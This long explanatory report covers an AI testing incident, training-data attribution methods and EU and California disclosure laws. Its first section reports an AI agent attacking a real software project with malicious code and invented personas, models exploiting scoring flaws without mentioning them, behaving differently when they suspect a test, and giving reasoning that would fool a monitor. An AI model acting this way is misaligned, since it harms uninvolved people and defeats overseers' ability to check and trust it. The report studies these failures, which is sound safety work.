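In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave a hacking exercise to Claude Mythos 5, a language model that Anthropic had deployed in June. The model worked as an agent, meaning it could run programs and use websites over many steps without supervision. It had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

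An explanation of this behaviour can draw on a record of the model's actions, the reason the model gave in its written reasoning, or a tested cause, which is a factor that changed the behaviour when investigators changed it. It is easy to mistake a stated reason for a tested cause, as Anthropic did that same month. On 30 July it reported three other incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, and suggested that the models had believed their targets were simulated. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

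### What the logs showed

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes the July exercise. On 28 July, security staff noticed unusual data leaving a testing system and stopped all the runs within about an hour. They then reviewed 122 runs by seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

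Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the most serious run. The instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route to the data. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then submitted harmful code to a public software project whose developers were not involved in the exercise, and invented people to press the maintainers to accept it. An outside developer recognised the code as malicious and a maintainer rejected it, but the model kept trying until the run reached its limit. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

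AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. Nobody had told the agent not to deceive people. These conditions made the behaviour possible but don't explain why the model did it. The faulty instructions can't be the whole cause either, because in some runs the model did this even when it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

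The record also doesn't establish what the model intended. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns against inferring bad intent from a bad action, and describes how Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after researchers inserted defamatory material about Anthropic into the real ones. This looked like deception, but closer inspection showed that the model had interpreted the material as an attempt to manipulate it, and it had been trained to ignore such attempts.

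### The reason the model gave

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the maintainers "personas" and treated them as part of the simulation. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. AISI and Anthropic investigated separately but shared findings, and both published their results on 23 October 2026.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, examines the arguments the model gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Many were poor. The model often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that the maintainer could not be a stranger because a legitimate exercise would never target one, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. Sometimes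 it cited dates in 2026 as signs of an artificial world, when 2026 was the actual year.

The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model seems to favour conclusions that would let it carry on with its task.

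Anthropic had found similar signs in September, when it examined a case in which Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public library during a different exercise. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from that run, without the preceding history, the copies were much more likely to recognise them as signs of a real system. This is a good test of bias because only the context had changed.

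### Editing the evidence and running the model again

The stated reason may still have influenced the attack, even if the arguments were bad. To test whether it did, AISI changed what the model had been told and ran it again. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's earlier work with a summary, because the model can only take in so much text. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They let some copies continue the task, with another model simulating the internet, and asked other copies about the maintainer.

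After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. This is strong evidence that a simple mistake about the maintainer did not keep the attack going. An explicit order had more effect than the clarifications. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs, though even that is worrying.

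The result is complicated by the fact that the answers and the actions came from separate copies. When the researchers questioned the working copies after every step, the copies said more often that the maintainer was simulated as the task went on. A copy that would have answered correctly at the start may therefore have gone back to the wrong answer without good evidence.

Other models showed the same inconsistency. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, did not attack. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the inconsistency was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

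Anthropic reran the same incident from several points, also without real internet access. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of reruns from early points, but in 13% after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to say that its actions might harm real people. When reruns started in the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped on its own in 2% of them, and in only 5% when the transcript made clear that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that "momentum" had built up.

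The results of the two inquiries seem to conflict on whether a warning helps, probably largely because AISI made its edits when the model had already prepared the attack and was about to carry it out. AISI also supplied facts and left the model to draw the conclusion, whereas Anthropic wrote the concern about harm into the model's reasoning. The drop to 13% therefore shows that this concern can prevent an attack, but not that the model would have reached it from the facts.

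| | Järviniemi and colleagues (AISI) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Written reasoning, direct questions, reruns with an edited summary, 100 further simulated scenarios | Transcripts, written reasoning, reruns from early and late points with edits |
| Suggested reason | Reasoning biased towards finishing the task | "Momentum" once an attack is under way |
| Confidence | Likely, but unconfirmed without information about training | A hypothesis, based on reruns that may not match the original |
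| Why newer models did better | Better training or more awareness of tests; AISI can't tell which | Better training may have contributed |

AISI analyzed what the model wrote and did, not its activations. Anthropic did read activations in its September assessment, using methods related to those that revealed how Claude adds. The results "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence. This evidence is too weak to establish what the model took its situation to be.

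### No culprit in the training data

AISI suspects that training favoured models that reach convenient conclusions, because those models finish more tasks. It calls its evidence for this relatively indirect, since it does not know how Anthropic trained the model.

Anthropic searched its training data back to the Claude 4 series. It found examples of biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. But the examples did not become more frequent as training went on. Anthropic takes this to mean that its training tasks do not directly encourage biased reasoning, which counts against the simplest version of AISI's hypothesis. It found no single root cause.

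The fault was easier to trace in Claude Opus 4.6, where the unwanted Russian answers led back to badly translated training examples. Biased reasoning can appear in any subject and has no marker as obvious as Russian text to search for.

### Better training, or better at spotting tests?

Both inquiries found that newer Anthropic models behaved much better. AISI tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios, each with a hacking exercise and an outsider the model was not supposed to attack. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to the outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

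How much the newer models improved depends heavily on the test. In Anthropic's October reruns, newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. In a replica that Anthropic built for its September assessment, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

Anthropic suggests that improved training may be part of the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), which compares the inquiries. The September assessment contains some direct evidence for this. When Anthropic added more exercises in good conduct to reinforcement learning, the models showed less biased reasoning on a test not used in their training.

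AISI offers a rival explanation, that the newer models more often recognised the scenarios as tests of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs in the 100 scenarios, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of conduct 45% of the time. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility far more often during their runs, so they may behave worse when they don't suspect a test.

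Both explanations could be partly right, but AISI's caution seems justified because the whole improvement was measured in tests. Anthropic's training experiment shows that its method can reduce biased reasoning, but not how much of the drop in attacks came from that reduction.

Not every newer model has improved. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. In the 100 scenarios, it tried to deliver harmful code in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were made up. It might have acted differently on the real internet, but recognising the simulation was not enough to make it keep to the rules of its task.

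AISI could make its tests safer without first establishing the cause. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designs them, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic, however, needs to know the cause if it wants to train the behaviour away. Outsiders can check very little of this because only a few researchers at the two organisations could analyse the unredacted transcripts. AISI is sharing them with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review.

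### Hints that models did not mention

AISI considers the model's written reasoning "crucial" to its investigation, but admits that it is unclear how to verify evidence from the model being investigated. One way to measure how reliable the reasoning is would be to plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME similarly, using models whose important words they already knew.

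Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used multiple-choice questions to test whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers asked each question once without help and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

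In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a scoring flaw that let a wrong answer earn full marks. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in their reasoning in fewer than 2% of cases, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have missed nearly all of the cheating.

Both models are long out of date, and the questions made omissions easy because a model can follow a hint without mentioning it. An agent that works for hours, however, has to write down much of its plan to keep track of it. In AISI's incident, the reasoning showed the model planning its deceptions. In Anthropic's reruns, a change to the reasoning cut the attack rate from 83% to 13%, which shows that this text can also influence what happens next.

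Newer measurements still show large gaps. In AISI's reruns of the incident, the models' written reasoning included some consideration of harm to real people in 11% to 57% of attacks, depending on the model. In the other attacks, the model may never have considered the harm, or it may have done so without writing it down, and readers can't tell which from the text.

A model's reasoning can also contradict its output. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. For its system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), testers let models continue runs that already contained actions undermining research. Mythos Preview's output did not match its written reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6.

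Mythos 5's claim about "personas" raises another kind of problem, because the model did write down a reason, at length, and the reason was consistent with its actions. A reader who trusted that reason would have concluded that nobody was in danger. Anthropic found that one of its monitoring programs, which reads written reasoning, would have accepted the same claim in the September case and missed the incident.

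This claim sometimes appears in models' output during real work too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that 0.76% of its internal traffic showed signs of a model treating its situation as simulated. They recommend that testers treat a harmful action as important evidence even if the model's output includes a claim that nothing around it is real.

### A penalty in the wrong place

Training can accidentally make written reasoning less reliable. On 13 October 2026, Google described such a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, it had accidentally subjected a model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

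A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking the shortcut or by no longer writing about it, and training does not distinguish between the two. Anyone who had counted only the shortcuts the model wrote about would have thought it was improving. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The result also limits what anyone can infer from a measurement like the hint experiment. How much a model reveals depends partly on how its developer trained it, so a good score for one model is weak evidence that its successor will do well.

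After the summer's incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low", and attributed the change to increased uncertainty. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk was still low for Mythos 5.2, although that model's written reasoning may cover less of what it does.

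OpenAI's models are becoming harder to test because their reasoning refers to simulation more and more often. In AISI's 100 scenarios, GPT-5.5 stated in fewer than 10% of runs that the results of its actions were made up, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24% and GPT-6 Astra in 89%. Järviniemi and colleagues expect that such statements could become even more common in later models. They left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it recognised simulations too often for them to be confident in the results. They are working on more realistic simulations.

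## Tracing a chatbot's answer back to its training data

Anthropic's researchers could trace Claude Opus 4.6's unwanted Russian answers to badly translated training examples because they had access to the training data. People outside an AI company usually can't search the data its models were trained on. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes the training data of its OLMo language models, and in April 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that links the models' answers to that data. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) presents the tool as a way for anyone to inspect where a model may have learned a particular sequence of words.

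OLMoTrace highlights passages in a chatbot's answer that appear word for word in its training data, and shows the documents that contain them. For the model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from every stage of training. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) tested the tool on 98 conversations. Searches took an average of 4.46 seconds for answers that averaged 458 tokens.

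### From an answer to a list of documents

OLMoTrace works in five steps:

1. Starting from each word of the answer, find the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data. Drop any run that lies inside a longer one. A run can't continue past a full stop or a line break.
2. Keep the most distinctive runs, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To find them, multiply together the frequencies of all the tokens in a run. The product is lowest for long runs of rare tokens.
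3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each run, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping runs, and merge extracts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that favours documents sharing many of the rarer words in the question and answer.

The first step would take far too long if the program had to read trillions of tokens for each answer, so Ai2 built an index in advance. The index, called a suffix array, lists every position in the training data, sorted like a dictionary by the text that starts there. To look up part of an answer, the program finds where that text would belong in the list. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so about 40 comparisons are enough. If the training data don't contain the whole text, the longest match for its beginning is in the entry just before or just after that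 place, so a single search finds it.

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo wrote, "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," and OLMoTrace highlighted the whole phrase and listed ten documents containing those exact words. A reader could open one, see the surrounding text and usually follow a link to the original web page to judge whether the source was reliable.

A match doesn't always cover a whole claim. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), one match in an answer about the singer Celine Dion ends with "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and the next begins with "Charlemagne, Quebec", so neither supports the claim that she was born in Charlemagne.

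The documents are also not always relevant. Liu and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o as a judge, and it rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant to the conversation. And because OLMoTrace needs exact matches, it can miss a source after small changes to the text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that after variables were renamed, OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method on code passages longer than 15 tokens.

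The method would work for any language model, but only someone who has the full training data can build the index. Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't run such a search for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

### Why a match is not a cause

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The tool compares finished text with training text and doesn't examine the model's weights. For example, OLMo correctly solved a competition problem, and one line of its calculation appeared word for word in the training data. The match doesn't show whether the model memorised that line or worked it out. Researchers had to change Claude's activations to tell whether its answer about Dallas came from memory or reasoning.

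The model might also have given the same answer without the matching documents. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of. It had learned roughly 660 of them. For each of these, they removed the sentences that mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model still learned roughly 400. The filter may have missed some sentences, such as those with unusual spellings, but the model had probably also learned from indirect evidence, which a search for matching text can't trace to particular documents.

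### Estimating what one example contributed

Influence functions are an attempt to measure the contribution itself. They estimate how a model's output would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less during training. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. In the version that Sindlinger and colleagues use, the influence of training example z on output z′ is

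influence = ∇L(z′)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is low when the model gives a text a high probability. The gradients ∇L(z′) and ∇L(z) measure how the loss on the output z′ and the training example z would change with each of the model's weights. If training on either text would change the weights in similar directions, the influence tends to be positive, meaning the output would be less likely without the example. H, the Hessian, describes how steeply the training loss curves around the final weights. Its inverse corrects for the fact that changing some weights would raise the loss on the rest of the training data more than changing others. Dividing the influence by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in the loss on the output from removing z.

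The formula can be checked on an invented model with a single weight, which predicts the same number every time. Its 100 training values average 30, so training sets the weight to 30. The loss is half the squared error, which makes H equal to 1. For a new case whose true value is 40, the loss is 50 and the gradient is 30 − 40 = −10. For a training value of 50, the gradient is −20. The influence is therefore 200, and removing that value should raise the loss by 200 / 100 = 2. Retraining on the other 99 values moves the weight to about 29.8 and raises the loss by 2.04, close to the estimate.

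This works when the loss has a single lowest point and training reaches it, but language models rarely meet either condition. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets the score as the trained model's response to giving an example more weight, not as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without that example.

The other problem is the size of H, which has a billion times a billion entries for a model with a billion weights, so researchers have to simplify. Some methods leave H out and just compare gradients. Others, such as K-FAC, approximate H layer by layer from much smaller tables. Researchers also compress the gradients and often score only a sample of the training data.

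In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, using a refinement of K-FAC called EK-FAC. According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary of that work, the influence scores seemed to depend more on the text's surface features than on its meaning. Grosse's team based this on reading examples, whereas newer studies test the scores by retraining.

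### Retraining the model to check

Researchers usually retrain the model many times, each time leaving out a random subset of the training data, and compare the measured changes in its output with the predicted changes. They score the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions rank the subsets correctly and about 0 if they are no better than chance.

The best scores so far come from *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which calculates influence without approximating H. The method fixes everything random about training, such as the model's starting weights and the order of the examples, so that the same data always produce the same model. It then goes backwards through the training run, one update at a time, and adds up how a small change in each example's weight would have altered the final output. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it on Google's Gemma-2B during fine-tuning, a short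 extra round of training on a smaller dataset. When they removed 1% of that data, the correlation was 0.97, while older methods did no better than chance.

That accuracy requires as much computation for each output examined as three to five training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by measuring combinations of outputs and estimating the individual results from them, but the largest language model tested had only 92 million weights.

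MAGIC has also failed on a full training run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. On the full run of 30,518 steps, almost 45% of the scores grew too large for the computer to represent. After the researchers limited this growth, the correlation was about 0.2, close to chance, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 over stretches of 100 steps.

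Even accurate scores for single examples applied to only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed or other training settings, the ranking of the same examples changed completely. The kinds of data that mattered stayed the same. A model solved none of 200 test problems after the researchers deleted all the worked examples of arithmetic from its training data, but it solved 148 after they deleted the same amount of data at random. A statement such as "the model learned this from worked examples" is therefore much safer than one that names a particular page.

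Other researchers accept less accuracy to examine many answers. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) stores a heavily compressed gradient for each training example and reuses it for every query. On a small version of GPT-2, LoRIF reached a correlation of 0.34 and scored 487 outputs in under five minutes. EK-FAC reached 0.39 but took 20 hours. Li and colleagues also removed 50 training examples one at a time, repeating each removal with 50 random seeds, and found a correlation of about 0.40 with the measured effects.

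Li and colleagues then ran LoRIF on a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. After a slow first pass over the data, the setting that used the fewest resources scored 1,000 answers in less than four minutes. Its accuracy at that size is much less certain, because repeatedly retraining such a large model to check it was impractical. They have not yet tested LoRIF on a full set of pretraining data, the huge body of text from which a model first learns.

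Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring examples contain what the model needed to learn. They looked at facts that the model failed to learn once the relevant sentences had been removed. For these, at most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both things that the fact connects, such as Paris and France. On the Wikipedia data, about two-thirds mentioned only one. Results for grammar ranged from 30% to 86%, depending on the rule. Some of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. For instance, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself", though an exact-match search would hardly connect them.

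### Sources that AI search tools cite

Perplexity and ChatGPT's web search fetch documents while answering and add them to the model's input. The pages they cite are therefore input data and may never have been in the training data. Unlike an influence score, a citation is easy to check, because anyone can open the page and see whether it supports the claim.

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or incorrect attributions) in 31% of the answers, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Gemini did worst, with significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

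Answers have since become more accurate but not easier to check. The start-up Oumi tested 4,326 Google searches that produced AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's results. Search Engine Land reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% when Google switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The share of answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to about 40%.

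Research tools that write long reports have a similar problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 questions. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 reduced the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

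These figures may overstate the problem. Language models judged the citations, and the researchers applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even though it may have applied only to the last one. Other tests have given better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system reached 65%. Companies have since released newer models. Still, a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

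A chatbot may cite a page that supports its claim even though the claim came from its training data. To find out, a developer could remove the page from the input and see whether the answer changes, which takes far less computation than retraining the model.

### What readers, developers and authors can learn

Of the three, a citation is the most useful to a reader checking whether an answer is true, but only if she opens it. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. OLMoTrace can show her that a phrase was in the training data and what kind of page it came from, but a false claim can match as well as a true one. Influence scores would help her least, since many of the top-ranked sentences only mention the right name.

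Developers can make better use of influence scores because they can test what the scores suggest. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes two researchers who wanted to know where Olmo 3 had learned to reason about people's feelings and intentions. They scored about 5.7 million documents, sampled from 1.26 billion, and combined the scores by category. Literature and other writing about personal life stood out. They then made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, and its score on a test of social reasoning fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. As outsiders, they could do this only because Ai2 had published the model and its data.

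An author may want to know whether a company used her work and whether it owes her money. If the company publishes its training data, a search like OLMoTrace's can answer the first question, although a short match may not be enough evidence. For example, when OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, OLMoTrace matched the words "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction whose author may not have been the first to write them.

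Influence scores could be used to set payments because they are meant to measure how much each work contributed, but Sindlinger and colleagues warn that this could lead to unfair compensation. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) treats the scores only as a complement to other measures of what data are worth. Lee and colleagues found that rankings of single examples change with the random seed, so an author's share could depend partly on chance. Payment for a large collection, such as a newspaper's archive, would be easier to defend, and a developer could check the collection's contribution by training a smaller model without it. Authors can't run any of these tests on a closed model, so they have to rely on what the developer discloses, voluntarily or because the law requires it.

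## What developers publish about their training data

Since 2 August 2025, European Union law has required developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to publish a summary of the models' training content. The requirement, in Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, also applies to developers who release their models under open licences. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as authors, exercise their rights.

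Researchers had already proposed voluntary versions. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The dataset's creators would explain why they made it, how they collected and cleaned the data, and which uses they advise against. A 2019 paper proposed model cards, short documents about a model's intended uses, test results and limits. The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026), a critical blog post, reports that every major AI company now publishes model cards, but that the cards usually leave out the training data. Many other developers publish no card. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, cite an analysis of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, where only 44.2% of models had one.

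### What the EU form requires

The Commission published a form for the summary on 24 July 2025. In the first part, developers identify the model, name any existing model they built it from, and give the languages in the data and the date of the newest material. They also tick a size range for each kind of data. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. OLMo's 4.6 trillion tokens would fall in the same range as a dataset a thousandth of that size. Open Future, an advocacy group that had drafted its own version of the form, criticises the Commission in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* for accepting ranges instead of precise figures.

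The second part is about sources, and the amount a developer must reveal depends on where the data came from.

| Source | What the developer must name | What it may describe in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Each one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind, with a link | Smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Nothing | Whether it has such licences, and for which kinds of data |
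| Other private datasets | The main ones, if they are publicly known | The rest |
| Websites it crawled | Its crawlers, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | The kinds of site and content |
| Users' data | Nothing | Whether it used chats with its models or data from its other services, and which kinds of service |
| Text or images made by AI | The general-purpose models that made them, if they are on the market | Other models |
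| Anything else, such as scanned papers | Nothing | The data and where they came from |

Smaller companies only have to list the top 5% of domain names or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

In the third part, developers describe how they removed illegal content and how they respected opt-outs, which EU copyright law lets rightsholders use to exclude their works from text and data mining. Developers can keep secret the individual works, the exact mix of sources and how they selected data. Pages that a chatbot fetches while answering are input data, so developers don't have to report them unless the model learns from them.

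A novelist would have trouble using such a form to find out whether her work was in the training data. If her publisher licensed her books to the developer, the developer only has to tick a box saying that it licensed some text. If the developer scraped her website, the form lists the address only if the site is among the top 10%. The Commission recommends that developers tell people about other sites on request, but this is voluntary.

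Her novels could also be in a public dataset small enough that the developer doesn't have to name it. If a developer's public text datasets total 5 trillion tokens, it must name any that exceed 150 billion. A collection of 200,000 novels with 100,000 tokens each contains only 20 billion, so the developer can describe it only in general terms.

For a model that enters the EU market on or after 2 August 2025, the summary is due by the day of release. For older models, developers have until 2 August 2027 and may leave gaps if they explain why they can't reasonably fill them. If developers later train a model on more data, they must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

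### From four summaries to 39

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues could find only four summaries, plus a similar document from Microsoft. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab, to which two of the three researchers belong, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39 summaries. Most of the leading developers had published at least one by then. The average grades were mostly C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The only summary it found from a Chinese developer was MiniMax's.

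The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and contacted developers that had not published the form. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

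The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool. Any person or company can use it, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (高, 2026). The novelist could complain that a developer left out its list of websites. But the AI Office does not check whether developers used particular works, so it would not find out whether one had used her novel.

### Can an author find her own work?

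The summary for Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, was the best of the five documents that Blankvoort and colleagues graded in January, scoring 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The developers had filled in every field and got full marks for describing their public datasets. An author with some technical skill could, in principle, follow the links to the large datasets and search them for her own text without the developers' help.

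Bria AI, whose model generates images, reports in its training data summary that it used only licensed data. This implies that Bria did not simply scrape a photographer's website, but she still can't tell whether her pictures were in a collection that someone else licensed to the company. The summary scored 95% for usefulness because the form requires very little information about licensed data, and Bria provided most of it. The graders saw only the documents, so a high score doesn't confirm that a summary matches the data.

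Anthropic publishes separate summaries for models in the same family, which show how the models differ, while Google covers whole groups of models in one document. But the AI Accountability Lab criticises Anthropic for vague wording, such as saying that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and found nothing in Anthropic's summary about which websites the company had scraped. In 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that it had scraped users' comments to train Claude. Reddit users can't tell from the summary whether their comments were included.

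The lab found that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most developers mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version. Each version contains pages collected in a particular period, so naming it would have let website owners check whether their pages were included. Mistral did not name its crawlers, so owners can't tell which ones to block. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol may not need a separate summary if it is based on Luna, but outsiders don't know whether it is.

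Some answers contain no information. In its document on the Phi-4 model, Microsoft answered the question of whether it had trained on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues gave the document 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. But Microsoft had not presented it as the legally required summary, which is not due until August 2027 because the company released Phi-4 before August 2025.

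### California's shorter summary, and xAI's lawsuit

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering twelve topics, including how they acquired and cleaned the data and whether the data contain copyrighted works or personal information. Data drawn from large parts of the web almost certainly do, so an individual author learns very little from that disclosure.

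OpenAI's disclosure under this law lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. These categories would also describe the training data of many other companies' models. Orr (2026) objects in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright holders cannot tell from the disclosure whether their work is included.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025 to block the state's training data law. It called training datasets trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argued that the law violates the US Constitution by making the company give up those secrets and by compelling it to speak.

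In early March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026). xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to overturn the decision, calling it "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). Orr described the appeal as still under way at the end of October, with the law in force.

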